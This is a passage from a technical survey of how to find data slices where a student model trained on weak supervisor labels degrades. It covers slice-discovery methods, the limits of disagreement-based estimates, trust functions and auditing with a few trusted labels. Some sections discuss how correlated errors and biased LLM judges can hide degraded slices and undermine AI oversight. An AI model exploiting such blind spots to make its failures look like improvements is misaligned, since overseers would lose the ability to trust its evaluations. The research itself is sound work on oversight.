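where c is the model's probability that the concept is present, and "change" is the resulting shift in the predicted class probabilities. It then clusters the mistakes by the model's predictions for the influential concepts.

One slice consisted of landbirds that the model classified as waterbirds after wrongly predicting "medium size". About 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data were waterbirds, so size, like the background, was a misleading cue. CB-SLICE needs true class labels to identify mistakes. The model also normally needs concept labels for training, although software can generate them.

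*BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) compares two language models, so its form is closer to a comparison between a student and its supervisor. The study used about 80 million words from websites, books, code and academic papers. It represented each word by 768 numbers for its meaning in context and two more for the probabilities the two models gave it. A sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks each vector into a small number of features, then found groups of words that one model predicted better than the other. Claude 3.5 Sonnet named the groups, and the researchers corrected or discarded bad names.

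In one comparison, the chat version of Llama 2 predicted text worse overall than the original, with a perplexity of 13.9 compared with 9.9 (lower is better). Yet the chat version did better on 17 of the 26 features that distinguished the two models, including those for narrative style and web markup. This doesn't mean it was better on most of the text, since the features cover only some of the words and some features are more common than others.

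BehaviorBox needs no human labels because the text itself contains the correct next word. A reply's text doesn't contain a correct label for whether the reply is harmful, so if the same technique were used to compare a student and supervisor on that judgement, it could describe where they disagree but not which of them is right.

Rao, Han and Huang (2026), in *AIA²*, represent each text as a vector that combines an embedding of its meaning with the classifier's predicted probability for each class. An algorithm links texts with similar vectors into a network and divides the network into tightly connected communities, which serve as slices.

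AIA² uses these slices to improve the training data. If a class makes up 30% of all examples but only 10% of a slice, it has a deficit of 20 percentage points there. AIA² selects that class's highest-loss examples in the slice and has a large language model write variations of them with the same label. It then retrains the classifier and searches for slices again.

Rao and colleagues tested AIA² on five text datasets. Its score on the worst group was 0.3 to 1.5 points higher than the best competing method's. Replacing the discovered slices with random ones lowered this score by 0.9 to 2.7 points. The slices also partly matched groups that the researchers had recorded but hidden from the algorithm. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, agreement was 0.56 to 0.64 on three datasets and 0.27 on a fourth. Once a classifier is trained, AIA² can find the slices without labels, but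 calculating the deficits and losses requires class labels.

A model can also be right for the wrong reason, in which case a search for errors will not find the problem. Mansouri (2026), in *Fisher-Glass Learning*, searched Waterbirds for images where the background could account for most of the classifier's output. The search looked for slices with a low value of

remaining information = smallest average of p(1 − p)(z − ab)² for any number a

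z is the classifier's score for the type of bird, b is the image's position on a scale from land to water, and p is the predicted probability of one type. If z is nearly a multiple of b, little information remains after accounting for the background. CLIP produced the scale from text descriptions. Mansouri did not access the background labels until after the final test, but the search used the true bird types to train the classifier and to examine each class separately.

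The classifier was 98.8% accurate on the discovered slice, and 97% of the slice was landbirds on land, the most common group in the training data. But a random direction worked about as well as the land-to-water scale, producing a slice that was 94.4% landbirds on land, with similar remaining information. The factor p(1 − p) may explain this, because it is close to zero whenever the classifier is confident, whatever the background. Mansouri did not test whether changing the backgrounds in the discovered slice would cause more errors than usual.

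A separate experiment on a known group shows why accurate slices can matter. Mansouri replaced the backgrounds in images of waterbirds on water. Accuracy was 93.2% with other water scenes and 40.6% with land scenes.

### Planted slices and human judgement

Researchers usually test slice discovery methods on data with planted slices, whose membership they hide from the method. The standard score, precision at 10, comes from the Domino paper. For each planted slice, the evaluator counts how many of the ten most typical members of each discovered slice belong to the planted slice. The score is the highest count divided by ten, so a count of eight gives 0.8. The final score is the average over all the planted slices. In the paper's tests, Domino accurately identified 36% of 1,235 slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods.

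Konforti and colleagues compared several methods on four image datasets. The table gives precision at 10 for concept bottleneck models trained first to predict concepts and then to predict classes.

| Dataset and planted slices | Domino | GEORGE | Spotlight | CB-SLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: birds on the wrong background | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.78 |
| CelebA: blond men, women with heavy makeup | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.00 | 0.92 |
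| MetaShift: cats outdoors, dogs indoors | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.20 | 0.82 |
| MNIST-Sum: two unusual types of digit pair | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

Konforti and colleagues think CB-SLICE probably led because it clusters only mistakes, which the planted slices are designed to produce. It also had the advantage of training labels that included background, hair colour and makeup, the attributes that define many of the planted slices. A slice that nobody suspected might have no corresponding concept in the labels.

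Low precision-at-10 scores can be due to chance. If a planted slice makes up 5% of the data, the best of 20 random groups of ten will contain about two of its members on average, for a score of 0.2. High scores can also be misleading, because they depend on only ten members of each slice. Domino scored 0.72 on Waterbirds, but only 17% of all the images in its matching slices belonged to the planted slices, compared with 70% for CB-SLICE. The metric also doesn't penalize a method for returning many meaningless slices along with the right one.

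Even a correct slice is useful only if people can tell what it represents. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), Johnson, Cabrera, Plumb and Talwalkar showed 15 people 40 slices from two discovery algorithms and asked them to form hypotheses about where an object detector did badly. The algorithms were somewhat more helpful than a simple baseline, but participants struggled to turn groups of images into hypotheses. Any hypothesis still needs to be checked on new data, since the original errors may be due to chance.

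### Subsets where better models do worse

Models that do better on test data from their training source usually also do better on data from elsewhere. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that this pattern can hide large subsets where the reverse is true.

In their largest example, the researchers trained 1,800 models on four collections of chest X-rays to separate images with a medical finding from those without one, then tested them on 71,433 images from a fifth collection. Across models, accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on unfamiliar data had a correlation of 0.86.

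Salaudeen and colleagues developed OODSelect to search for exceptions. It starts from a table of which models got which images right. For a chosen subset size, it gives each image a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights to make the correlation as negative as possible. They used some models to choose the subset and others to test it, so the result would not depend on quirks of the models used in the search.

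On a subset of 55,000 unfamiliar images, 77% of the total, models that did better on familiar data tended to do worse (correlation −0.60). For the overall trend to be positive, accuracy on the remaining 23% must have risen by more than about 3.3 points for each point lost on the subset. The losses could be small, because the correlation gives the direction of the trend but not their size.

Some datasets had subsets with correlations of −0.3 or below. The largest such subset made up about half of one dataset, a collection of online comments, but only 6% of another, a collection of sketches. Random subsets had strong positive correlations, and subsets of the most frequently misclassified examples had weak ones, so OODSelect was not just selecting hard examples.

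Wrong labels could explain part of the X-ray result. A program extracted the labels in the fifth collection from radiology reports, as in ChestX-ray14. A more capable model is more likely to give the true answer for a mislabelled image, and the test counts that answer as an error. A subset with many such images could therefore make better models look worse. The comparison with frequently misclassified examples doesn't rule this out, because nearly all models get those examples wrong, while this explanation concerns images on which better and worse models disagree.

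### How weak labels reverse the ranking

The same problem is worse when a developer has only the labels the student learned from. The student's measured error is then its disagreement rate with the supervisor. The table shows three hypothetical slices.

| Slice | Supervisor's true error | Student's behaviour | Measured error | Student's true error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | Copies every label | 0% | 40% |
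| B | 40% | Corrects every mistake | 40% | 0% |
| C | 0% | Makes new mistakes on 20% of cases | 20% | 20% |

A method that ranks slices by measured error puts B first and A last, the opposite of the true order. Only slice C is degraded, but it ranks below the slice where the student improved most.

A search with weak labels may still find degraded slices, since they always contain some disagreement, but it can't distinguish them from slices where the student has corrected its supervisor, even if the supervisor's error rate in each slice is known. In slice B, the supervisor's error rate and the disagreement rate are both 40%. The student makes no errors there if every disagreement is a correction, but it is wrong on 80% of the slice if every disagreement is a new mistake.

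The consequences depend on how each method uses labels.

| Method | Correct labels it needs | Likely effect of using weak labels instead |
|---|---|---|
| GEORGE | Class | Retrains the student to copy wrong labels in slice B |
| Spotlight | Class | Reports slice B and misses slice A |
| Domino | Class | Groups corrections in slice B as if they were errors |
| CB-SLICE | Class, usually concepts | Discards slice A before clustering |
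| AIA² | Class | Creates more training examples with slice B's wrong labels |
| BehaviorBox | None when predicting text | On a labelling task, finds disagreement but not who is right |
| Fisher-Glass search | Class | Sorts some images into the wrong class, but does not rank slices by error |

Methods that also retrain the model could do the most damage. In GEORGE's second stage, slice B would have the largest loss and so receive the most weight. If the student learned to reproduce the supervisor's labels there, its true error would rise from 0% to 40% while its measured error fell from 40% to 0%. AIA² would select the examples on which the student most confidently rejected a wrong label, then generate variations of them with the same wrong label.

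These problems come from the labels used to measure errors, not those used to train the student. OpenAI and Anthropic had true labels for the test sets in their weak-to-strong experiments, so their researchers could have run Spotlight or Domino on those sets. To search for degraded slices, they would need to replace the student's error with a comparison between the student and its supervisor. Each case could be scored +1 if only the student is wrong, −1 if only the supervisor is wrong, and 0 otherwise. A cluster with a positive average score would be a candidate.

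Labels for slice membership can be wrong as well. Gannamaneni and colleagues had CLIP label pedestrians in street images by attributes such as age and how much of the person was hidden, then looked for combinations of attributes on which a detector did badly. If CLIP puts the wrong people in a group, the group's measured error moves towards that of everyone else. The researchers correct for this with

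true error in group = (q₀E₁ − (1 − q₁)E₀) ÷ (q₁ + q₀ − 1)

E₁ is the detector's error rate on people CLIP puts in the group, and E₀ is its error rate on everyone else. The share of CLIP's group who belong there is q₁, and the share of everyone else who don't belong in the group is q₀. If q₁ is 80%, q₀ is 95%, E₁ is 26% and E₀ is 11%, the detector's error rate on the group's true members is (0.95 × 26 − 0.20 × 11) ÷ 0.75, or 30%.

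This formula assumes that the detector's errors are unrelated to CLIP's. Gannamaneni and colleagues found that this was not always true, perhaps because both models have trouble with people who are far away or partly hidden. The formula also requires the detector's true error rates, so it can correct mistakes about who belongs to a group but not mistakes in the labels used to measure those rates. A similar correction for weak labels could not assume independence, because the student was trained on those labels and may have learned their mistakes too.

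## Predicting degraded slices without trusted labels

A developer without trusted labels can compare the student's answers with the supervisor's. When they disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. The student's accuracy on a slice of such questions can therefore differ from the supervisor's by at most the rate at which they disagree on that slice.

### What disagreement can show

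Let *c* be the share of a slice on which the student corrects the supervisor, and *n* the share on which it makes a new mistake. Every disagreement is one or the other, so

disagreement rate = c + n

student accuracy − supervisor accuracy = c − n

Neither share can be negative, so the change in accuracy must lie between minus the disagreement rate and plus the disagreement rate. If the two models disagree on 3% of a slice, the student can be at most three points worse there. If they disagree on 30%, it could be 30 points worse or 30 points better. The same relationship can be written as

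change in accuracy = disagreement rate × (2w − 1)

where *w* is the share of disagreements in which the student is right. Anyone can measure the disagreement rate, but finding *w* requires correct answers or an assumption that replaces them. With more than two possible answers, both models can be wrong when they disagree. The limits still hold, but this last formula doesn't.

Low disagreement can therefore show that a slice hasn't got much worse, but the developer must measure it on that slice. An overall rate of 3% could come entirely from a slice that makes up 3% of the data, with the models disagreeing on every example in it. Low disagreement also doesn't mean that the answers are good. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*, points out that two experts who disagree can't both be perfect, but two who always agree may both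 be right every time or wrong every time.

An upper limit on the supervisor's error rate can be enough to show that the student is worse than the supervisor on a slice. Suppose a developer knows that the supervisor is wrong on at most 10% of a slice, and the student disagrees with it on 30%. At most 10 points of that disagreement can be corrections, so at least 20 must be new mistakes, and the student's error rate is at least 10 points higher than the supervisor's. In general, the student must be worse whenever the disagreement rate is more than twice the supervisor's error rate. This test is most useful on slices where the supervisor is known to be reliable.

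Knowing how common each answer should be also helps. In an example from Corrada-Emmanuel, GPT-4 compared 25 pairs of replies and called three of them ties. If eight were really ties, it recognized at most three of the eight. Similarly, if 30% of the requests in a slice are harmful and a student flags only 10%, it must miss at least two-thirds of the harmful ones, though the supervisor may have missed even more.

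### Two worlds with the same unlabelled data

Even with more unlabelled data, we can't always tell whether the student has improved. Li and Cai prove this with two imaginary worlds that we can't distinguish without correct labels. The task is to predict a number from three features, *u*, *z* and *v*. Each is +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of the others. The supervisor's label is 2u + z + v. The student can use *u* and *z* but not *v*, so with enough data it learns to predict 2u + z.

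| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | ½u + v | −½u − v |
| Supervisor's label minus truth | 1.5u + z | 2.5u + z + 2v |
| Supervisor's average squared error | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student's prediction minus truth | 1.5u + z − v | 2.5u + z + v |
| Student's average squared error | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Student's gain over supervisor | −1 | +3 |

Because the features are independent and average zero, each average squared error is the sum of the squared coefficients. In World 1, for example, the supervisor's error is 1.5² + 1² = 3.25. The student ignores *v* in both worlds. This hurts in World 1, where the supervisor used *v* correctly, and helps in World 2, where the supervisor had the sign of *v* wrong.

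The inputs, the weak labels and the student's predictions are the same in both worlds. A method that uses only these must give the same answer in both, so it will be wrong in one of them. Choosing at random doesn't help, since the chance of error in the worse world is still at least one half. Training more students on the same weak labels doesn't help either. The ceiling model has an error of only 1 in both worlds, so the student is capable of doing well.

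The supervisor in this example is very poor. Always predicting zero would give an error of 1.25 in either world, and in World 2 the supervisor's labels tend to have the wrong sign. A developer who knew that the labels were positively related to the truth could rule out World 2. But the same problem can occur with a much better supervisor. Suppose its label is u + v and the student learns u. If the truth is u + ¼v, the supervisor's error is 0.56 and the student's is 0.06. If the truth is u + ¾v, these errors are reversed. The labels are positively related to the truth in both cases, and a developer still can't distinguish the cases using the unlabelled data.

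Li and Cai prove their result for the average over a whole dataset and don't discuss slices. The extension to slices is an inference, but a short one. A whole dataset is itself a slice, so a method that could always determine the sign of the gain on a slice could also determine it for the average, which is impossible. Their algebra also holds for each example separately, so for any slice

gain = average of (g² − s²) − 2 × average of f(g − s)

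where *g* is the weak label, *s* is the student's prediction and *f* is the truth. A developer can calculate the first average but not the second. Each slice has its own unknown second average, and even knowing its value for the whole dataset would not determine it for each slice.

### Which errors the student absorbs

The two worlds also show why a supervisor's accuracy is a poor guide to its value as a teacher. For a student that finds the closest match to the weak labels among the linear functions it can represent, Li and Cai show that

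gain = supervisor error that the student can't represent − part of the truth that the student can't represent

where both quantities are average squares. In World 1 the supervisor's error doesn't involve *v*, so the gain is 0 − 1 = −1. In World 2 the error includes 2v, so the gain is 4 − 1 = 3. The supervisor is much less accurate in World 2, but more of its error is of a kind that the student can't absorb.

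Another of the paper's examples compares two cases in which the supervisors' average squared error is 5. The student's error is 3 in one case and 6 in the other, and the only difference is whether the student can represent the supervisors' largest errors. In a simulation with many supervisors, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors were spread evenly in all directions and 0.34 when they had more structure. All the paper's experiments use synthetic data, and the theory covers squared error and linear students, so it applies to a fully retrained language model only by analogy.

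Several assumptions can restore some of the missing information:

- **The student can represent the truth.** The gain then equals the misfit, as in the theorem by Charikar and colleagues. This settles the average but not the slices, as the earlier example of a student that could learn only a constant showed.
- **The student can almost represent the truth.** If the part it can't represent has a root-mean-square size of at most ρ, the gain lies between misfit − 2ρ√misfit and misfit + 2ρ√misfit. In the two worlds, the misfit and ρ are both 1, so the range runs from −1 to 3, which are exactly the gains in the table.
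- **The developer knows how training turned the truth into weak labels.** The developer can then work backwards from the labels to part of the truth. This determines every average gain only if the student's predictions have no component in the directions that the supervisors' training erased.
- **Three or more supervisors make suitably unrelated mistakes.** Their labels then reduce the problem of how to combine them to one unknown number, but don't determine whether the student beats the supervisors.

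Li and Cai note that unlabelled data can't confirm either of the last two assumptions. Relying on a false assumption can be worse than making none. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) simulated a method that infers the right answers from repeated judgements by language models. When the judgements were worse than chance, the method ranked items backwards, with an ROC AUC of 0.27. A supervisor that is systematically wrong on one slice could cause the same reversal there.

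Simpler signals also depend on assumptions. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (2025) notes that many estimates of a model's accuracy based on its unlabelled predictions have correlated poorly, or even negatively, with its true accuracy. A student's confidence spread and the overlap density of its training data can also be measured without correct labels, but a developer can't use either to determine which side is right in a particular disagreement.

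### Trust functions

A more direct approach is to predict when the supervisor is right. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, trained a small neural network to do this from the supervisor's internal state as it finished its answer. They called the network's output a trust score and trained the student only on the weak labels with the highest scores. In one test, the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model supervised the 14-billion-parameter version on five sets of multiple-choice questions. The student's average accuracy was 87.1%, compared with 87.0% after training on correct labels and 86.0% after training on randomly chosen weak labels.

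The trust function itself needs correct labels, though they can come from a different dataset. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers used MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. For mathematics they used the MATH dataset, and for chess they used puzzles from the website Lichess. In a separate chess test, the trust function's ROC AUC was 0.76 with 100 labelled examples, 0.84 with 1,000 and 0.96 with 50,000.

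The table shows how well the MMLU-trained functions transferred to the five other datasets. "Labels correct" is the share of correct labels among those the function selected for training.

| Dataset | OLMo2-1B supervisor: AUC | Labels correct | Qwen3-0.6B supervisor: AUC | Labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 | 100% |
| ARC-Easy | 1.00 | 99% | 1.00 | 100% |
| ARC-Challenge | 1.00 | 98% | 1.00 | 100% |
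| SciQ | 0.78 | 92% | 0.85 | 98% |
| SocialIQA | 0.69 | 76% | 0.76 | 91% |
| Average | 0.89 | 93% | 0.92 | 98% |

Results were worse than average on SocialIQA, which asks about social situations. About a quarter of the labels selected from the OLMo2 supervisor were wrong. A trust function trained on chess and used on multiple-choice questions had an average AUC of only 0.556, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. A developer therefore can't assume that a trust function will work on a new kind of case.

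Uzunoğlu and colleagues tested the method on whole datasets and did not look for rare slices within them. They leave to future work whether it favours or suppresses particular demographic or ideological viewpoints. On chess, it selected easier puzzles than random sampling did, so a slice of difficult cases could lose most of its training examples. The researchers also describe a way to choose a cut-off so that no more than 10% of the selected labels are likely to be wrong. This limit applies to the selected labels as a whole, so a slice that made up 5% of them could have only wrong labels without exceeding it.

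Trust scores could in principle also be used to predict degraded slices, although the researchers used them only to choose training data. If *t* is the average trust score on the cases where the student and supervisor disagree, then for yes-or-no questions

estimated change in accuracy = disagreement rate × (1 − 2t)

Suppose the student and supervisor disagree on 20% of a slice, and the average trust score on those cases is 70%. The supervisor would then be right and the student wrong on 14% of the slice, and the reverse would hold on 6%, so the student's accuracy would be eight points lower than the supervisor's. This estimate is reliable only if the trust scores are accurate for disagreements in that slice. Scores that are accurate over all cases are probably too high where a good student disagrees, because its disagreement is evidence that the supervisor is wrong, and the estimate would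 then exaggerate the loss.

*DC-W2S* (Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues, 2026) estimates reliability from agreement instead. Several automatic labellers judge each step in a language model's reasoning about genes. A label counts as more reliable if the labellers agree on it and on the 20 most similar steps. If the labellers all make the same mistake, the wrong label will look reliable. If a slice has fewer than 21 steps, some of the 20 similar steps must come from outside it. The method also relies on trusted labels, because the labellers use the correct final answer to judge the steps. The supporting theory assumes that each reliability score equals the probability that the label is right.

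### Failure profiles within and between model families

Developers might also predict a strong model's weaknesses from those of smaller models. In *CRITICL*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) collected wrong answers to mathematics problems from three small Qwen models and three small Llama models. They used GPT-4o-mini to sort the mistakes into types, such as misreading the problem or skipping a logical step, then compared how common each type was in the small models and in a large model from each family.

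| Small models | Large model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.91 |
| Llama | Llama-3.1-70B | 0.88 |
| Llama | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Llama-3.1-70B | 0.43 |

Combining the three small models worked better than using any one of them. The smallest Qwen model alone had a correlation of 0.79 with the largest. The correlations between model families are weak evidence of any relationship. If they cover the paper's default 20 types of mistake, a correlation of about 0.45 is only just significant at the 5% level.

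Criticisms of one model family's mistakes did help a model from another family, however. Wu and colleagues put criticisms of the small models' mistakes into the large models' prompts to help the large models avoid similar mistakes. Across three sets of mathematics problems, criticisms of Llama's mistakes raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-72B from 68.8% to 70.3%, and criticisms of smaller Qwen models' mistakes raised it to 71.6%.

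To identify mistakes, the researchers needed the correct answers to about 15,000 training problems from the GSM8K and MATH datasets. They checked GPT-4o-mini's sorting against human annotators on 100 examples and found substantial agreement. They did not test rare slices, and the large models did not learn from the small models' labels.

A failure profile also doesn't show which problems the mistakes occur on. Two models might both misread the problem in 30% of their mistakes, one on long problems and the other on problems with unfamiliar units. Even perfectly matched profiles would mainly help predict mistakes that the student shares with its supervisor, and shared mistakes can't make a slice degraded. The profiles are more useful for finding slices where both models do badly, which a search for disagreement between them would miss.

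### Similar errors and the limits of a third opinion

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured whether two models make similar mistakes. Accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so the researchers' similarity score subtracts the agreement they would expect from independent models:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

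Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions with accuracies of 70% and 80%. If their mistakes were independent, they would both be right on 56% of questions and both wrong on 6%, so their expected agreement is 62%. If they actually agree on 81%, their similarity is (0.81 − 0.62) ÷ (1 − 0.62), or 0.5. A developer can measure the observed agreement on a slice without correct labels, but calculating the expected agreement requires knowing both models' accuracy there, which takes correct labels to measure.

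The researchers compared how similar the supervisor and student were before training with how much the student improved from weak-to-strong training, using 12 pairs of models and 15 of the language tasks from OpenAI's study. Students improved more when their supervisors made different mistakes, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and improvement. Much of this reflected differences in accuracy between supervisor and student, and controlling for those differences weakened the correlation to −0.35. All the tasks had correct answers, and the analysis treats each task as a whole, so it doesn't show whether similarity predicts losses on rare slices.

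Goel and colleagues also divided the test questions by whether the supervisor and the ceiling model were right. Students answered 71.9% of questions correctly where only the ceiling model was right, and 42.2% where only the supervisor was right. Some loss relative to the supervisor was almost inevitable in the second group, because the supervisor got every question in it right. Identifying this group also requires correct labels.

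Without correct labels, a developer might ask another strong model to settle each disagreement. But in one study, language models used as judges favoured models that make mistakes similar to their own, even after accounting for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct, and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On multiple-choice versions of the same questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%.

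This bias could make a degraded slice look improved. Suppose a student and its supervisor disagree on 20% of a slice, and the student is right in 40% of those cases. The student's accuracy is then four points lower than the supervisor's. If the judge repeats half of the student's mistakes in these cases and gets everything else right, it will agree with the student in 70% of the disagreements. To the developer, the student would appear eight points more accurate than the supervisor.

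Using a judge from another company may not prevent shared errors. Goel and colleagues studied 130 language models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models were more likely to choose the same wrong answer. Sharing a developer or an architecture increased the similarity further.

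### When the supervisor is a person

Experiments on weak-to-strong training usually use a small language model in place of a human supervisor. Qwen and Llama have broadly similar designs and both learned from large amounts of text, but their failure profiles matched only weakly. Humans learn in a very different way, so a small model may be a poor guide to which slices a human would label badly.

Language models learned from text that people wrote, and they share some human errors. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025) looked at multiple-choice questions with three wrong options. When a model with half a billion parameters was wrong, it chose the students' most common wrong answer 51.6% of the time, and a 72-billion-parameter model did so 59.3% of the time. Choosing randomly among the wrong answers would give about 33%. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), a study of everyday reasoning,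 found that changing a single word could make a problem harder or easier for people and models alike.

LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, compared people's and models' wrong answers to visual puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples. They searched for short programs that reproduced each wrong answer and found them for about half of the human and machine errors. Both people and models tended to use rules that were too simple or that fitted only some of the examples. The order of the examples may also have influenced people. On one half of the puzzles, 41% of the human errors that fitted only some examples fitted the ones shown first.

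These studies show that people and models make some of the same kinds of mistakes, and sometimes choose the same wrong answers. None of them measured which slices get worse when a student is trained on people's labels. If a student shares its human supervisor's mistakes, it will correct fewer of them, and disagreement between the two won't reveal the mistakes they share. If their mistakes differ, the results of Goel and colleagues suggest that the student will gain more on average, but there will be more disagreements to settle.

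Trust functions also depend on reading the supervisor's internal state, which a developer can't do with a person. The developer would have to use other signals, such as how long the person took to answer, how confident they said they were, or whether other people agreed. The developer would need correct answers to learn how well any of these signals predicts a person's mistakes. Those answers should probably come from the same kind of task, because the trust function trained on chess failed on multiple-choice questions.

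## Auditing subgroups with a small set of trusted labels

To find out whether a student model has got worse on a slice, a developer needs some correct answers from that slice. Experts can often supply a few hundred, so the developer must decide which cases to show them.

### What a hundred labels can show

If a model is right on a share *a* of a slice, and experts check *n* random cases from it, the 95% margin of error is about

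margin = 1.96 × √(a(1 − a) ÷ n)

At 50% accuracy, 100 labels give a margin of error of about 10 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many labels, so a margin of 5 points takes nearly 400. A margin of 1 point takes about 9,600.

Most of the work in auditing a rare subgroup is finding its members. If the subgroup makes up 1% of the data, experts have to label about 10,000 randomly sampled examples to get 100 from it. If a program can recognize the members, such as requests in a particular language, experts need to label only those 100. A program can't do this for a subgroup that nobody has described.

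*KAISEN* (2026), a study of audits for clinical risk models, gives three reasons an audit might find no disparity between groups: there may be none, the audit may have examined the wrong features, or the subgroup may have been too small for the test to detect one. The result looks the same in each case, so the researchers tested their audit on synthetic data with a known disparity. A developer could similarly plant a degraded slice and check whether an audit finds it.

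### Labelling only the disagreements

Experts can label many fewer cases if they only need to know whether the student is less accurate than its supervisor. On a yes-or-no task, only cases where the two models disagree affect the difference in accuracy.

As an illustration, suppose they disagree on 10% of a slice. Experts label 100 random disagreements and find that the student is right on 30. Then

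change in accuracy = 0.10 × (2 × 0.30 − 1) = −0.04

margin = 0.10 × 2 × 1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 100) = 0.018

The student's error rate is 4 points higher than the supervisor's, plus or minus 1.8. A hundred random labels from the whole slice would include only about ten disagreements, and the margin would be about 6 points, too wide to show whether the student was worse. Reducing the margin to 1.8 points would take almost 1,200 random labels. The advantage over random sampling is smaller when the models disagree more often. If they disagreed on half the slice and the student was again right 30% of the time, random sampling would need only about twice as many labels.

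This method measures the difference between the student's and supervisor's error rates, but not how high either rate is. In the example, only the student is wrong on 7% of the slice, and only the supervisor is wrong on 3%. If both are right whenever they agree, the student's error rate is 7% and the supervisor's is 3%. If both are wrong on half the cases where they agree, the rates are 52% and 48%. To tell these situations apart, experts would also have to label some cases where the two agree.

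The developer also needs answers from both the supervisor and the strong model on many cases, since a slice with 10% disagreement must have about 1,000 cases to contain 100 disagreements. Collecting the supervisor's answers takes little effort if the supervisor is a model but a lot if it is a person.

### Combinations of attributes

A developer could repeat this check for every attribute they can name and still miss a subgroup on which the model performs worse. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) describes a classifier that accepts only black men and white women. If the four combinations of race and gender are equally common, it accepts half of each gender and half of each race. It looks fair on each attribute alone, but it rejects every black woman and every white man.

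The same pattern can hide a loss of accuracy. In this invented example, the four groups are the same size, and the table gives the student's accuracy minus the supervisor's, in percentage points.

| | Plain wording | Coded wording | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | +12 | −8 | +2 |
| Other languages | −8 | +12 | +2 |
| Both | +2 | +2 | +2 |

Checking by language alone or by wording alone would show a two-point gain in every group, even though the student is eight points worse on half the data.

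No developer can demand equal treatment for every conceivable subgroup, because the people a classifier gets wrong are themselves a subgroup. Kearns and colleagues therefore consider only groups that a simple rule can define, such as a combination of recorded attributes. With 20 yes-or-no attributes there are about a million such groups. The amount of data needed to measure them all grows only in proportion to the number of attributes, partly because the fairness condition gives small groups little weight:

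group's share of the data × gap between the group's rate and the overall rate ≤ γ

With γ at 0.01, a group making up 10% of the data can have a gap of at most 10 points. A group making up 1% can have any gap, so the condition does not protect it.

Finding the worst group is also computationally hard. Kearns and colleagues prove that it is equivalent to weak agnostic learning, which means finding a rule that does slightly better than a trivial one when no rule fits perfectly. This is intractable in the worst case, even for simple kinds of rule. Ordinary learning algorithms often succeed in practice, but a bad group may exist even if they don't find one.

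Kearns and colleagues turned the search into a game. A learner chooses a classifier, an auditor finds the group with the largest violation, and the learner is then penalized for errors on that group. They tested this on records from 1,994 US communities, predicting which had a high rate of violent crime. The auditor could define groups using 18 attributes, mostly about race. Always predicting a low rate would be wrong about 30% of the time. The learned classifiers ranged from 21% error with no measured unfairness to 12% error with unfairness of 0.025. For a group whose low-crime communities make up a tenth of the data, unfairness of 0.025 could be a 25-point gap in false alarms. These results were measured on the training data, so they don't show how well the fairness would carry over to new communities.

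Searching many groups also produces false alarms. If experts check 100 slices with 100 labels each, about five will appear to differ from their true accuracy by more than the margin of error, even if nothing is wrong. The developer should confirm each suspicious slice with fresh labels, because the original labels tend to understate the accuracy of slices selected for looking bad. At 100 labels each, confirming three slices would take 300 more. A 10-point margin that held for all 100 slices at once would take about 315 labels per slice, or 31,500 in total if the slices did not overlap.

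### Multiaccuracy and multicalibration

An auditor can also help to correct the errors it finds. Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, consider a model that predicts a probability *f* for each case, where the correct answer *y* is 0 or 1. The model is multiaccurate if every group in a chosen collection satisfies

size of the average of [membership × (f − y)] ≤ α

where membership is 1 for cases in the group and 0 for the rest, and the average is over all the data. Within a group, the average prediction can therefore be wrong by at most α divided by the group's share. If α is 0.01, the limit is 5 points for a group that makes up 20% of the data.

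*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced multicalibration, which applies the test at each level of prediction. Among group members whom the model gives an 80% chance of being positive, about 80% should be positive. Suppose a model gives half of a group 80% and the other half 20%, when the true rate is 50% in both halves. Its predictions are right on average, so it passes the multiaccuracy test but fails multicalibration. Neither test guarantees accuracy, since a model that gave everyone in this group 50% would pass both. *Low-Degree Multicalibration* (2022) describes multiaccuracy as much easier to achieve but weaker. The number of labels multiaccuracy requires grows with 1 ÷ α², where α is the permitted bias, so halving the bias takes four times as many labels.

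Kim and colleagues' algorithm, Multiaccuracy Boost, works as follows:

1. It calculates f − y for a sample of cases with trusted labels.
2. It trains a simple auditor, such as a small decision tree, to predict these differences from the inputs. It does this for all the cases, and separately for those the original model classified as positive and as negative.
3. If the auditor finds a pattern larger than α, the algorithm shifts the model's predictions to reduce it.
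4. It repeats the process with fresh labels until the auditor finds no such pattern.

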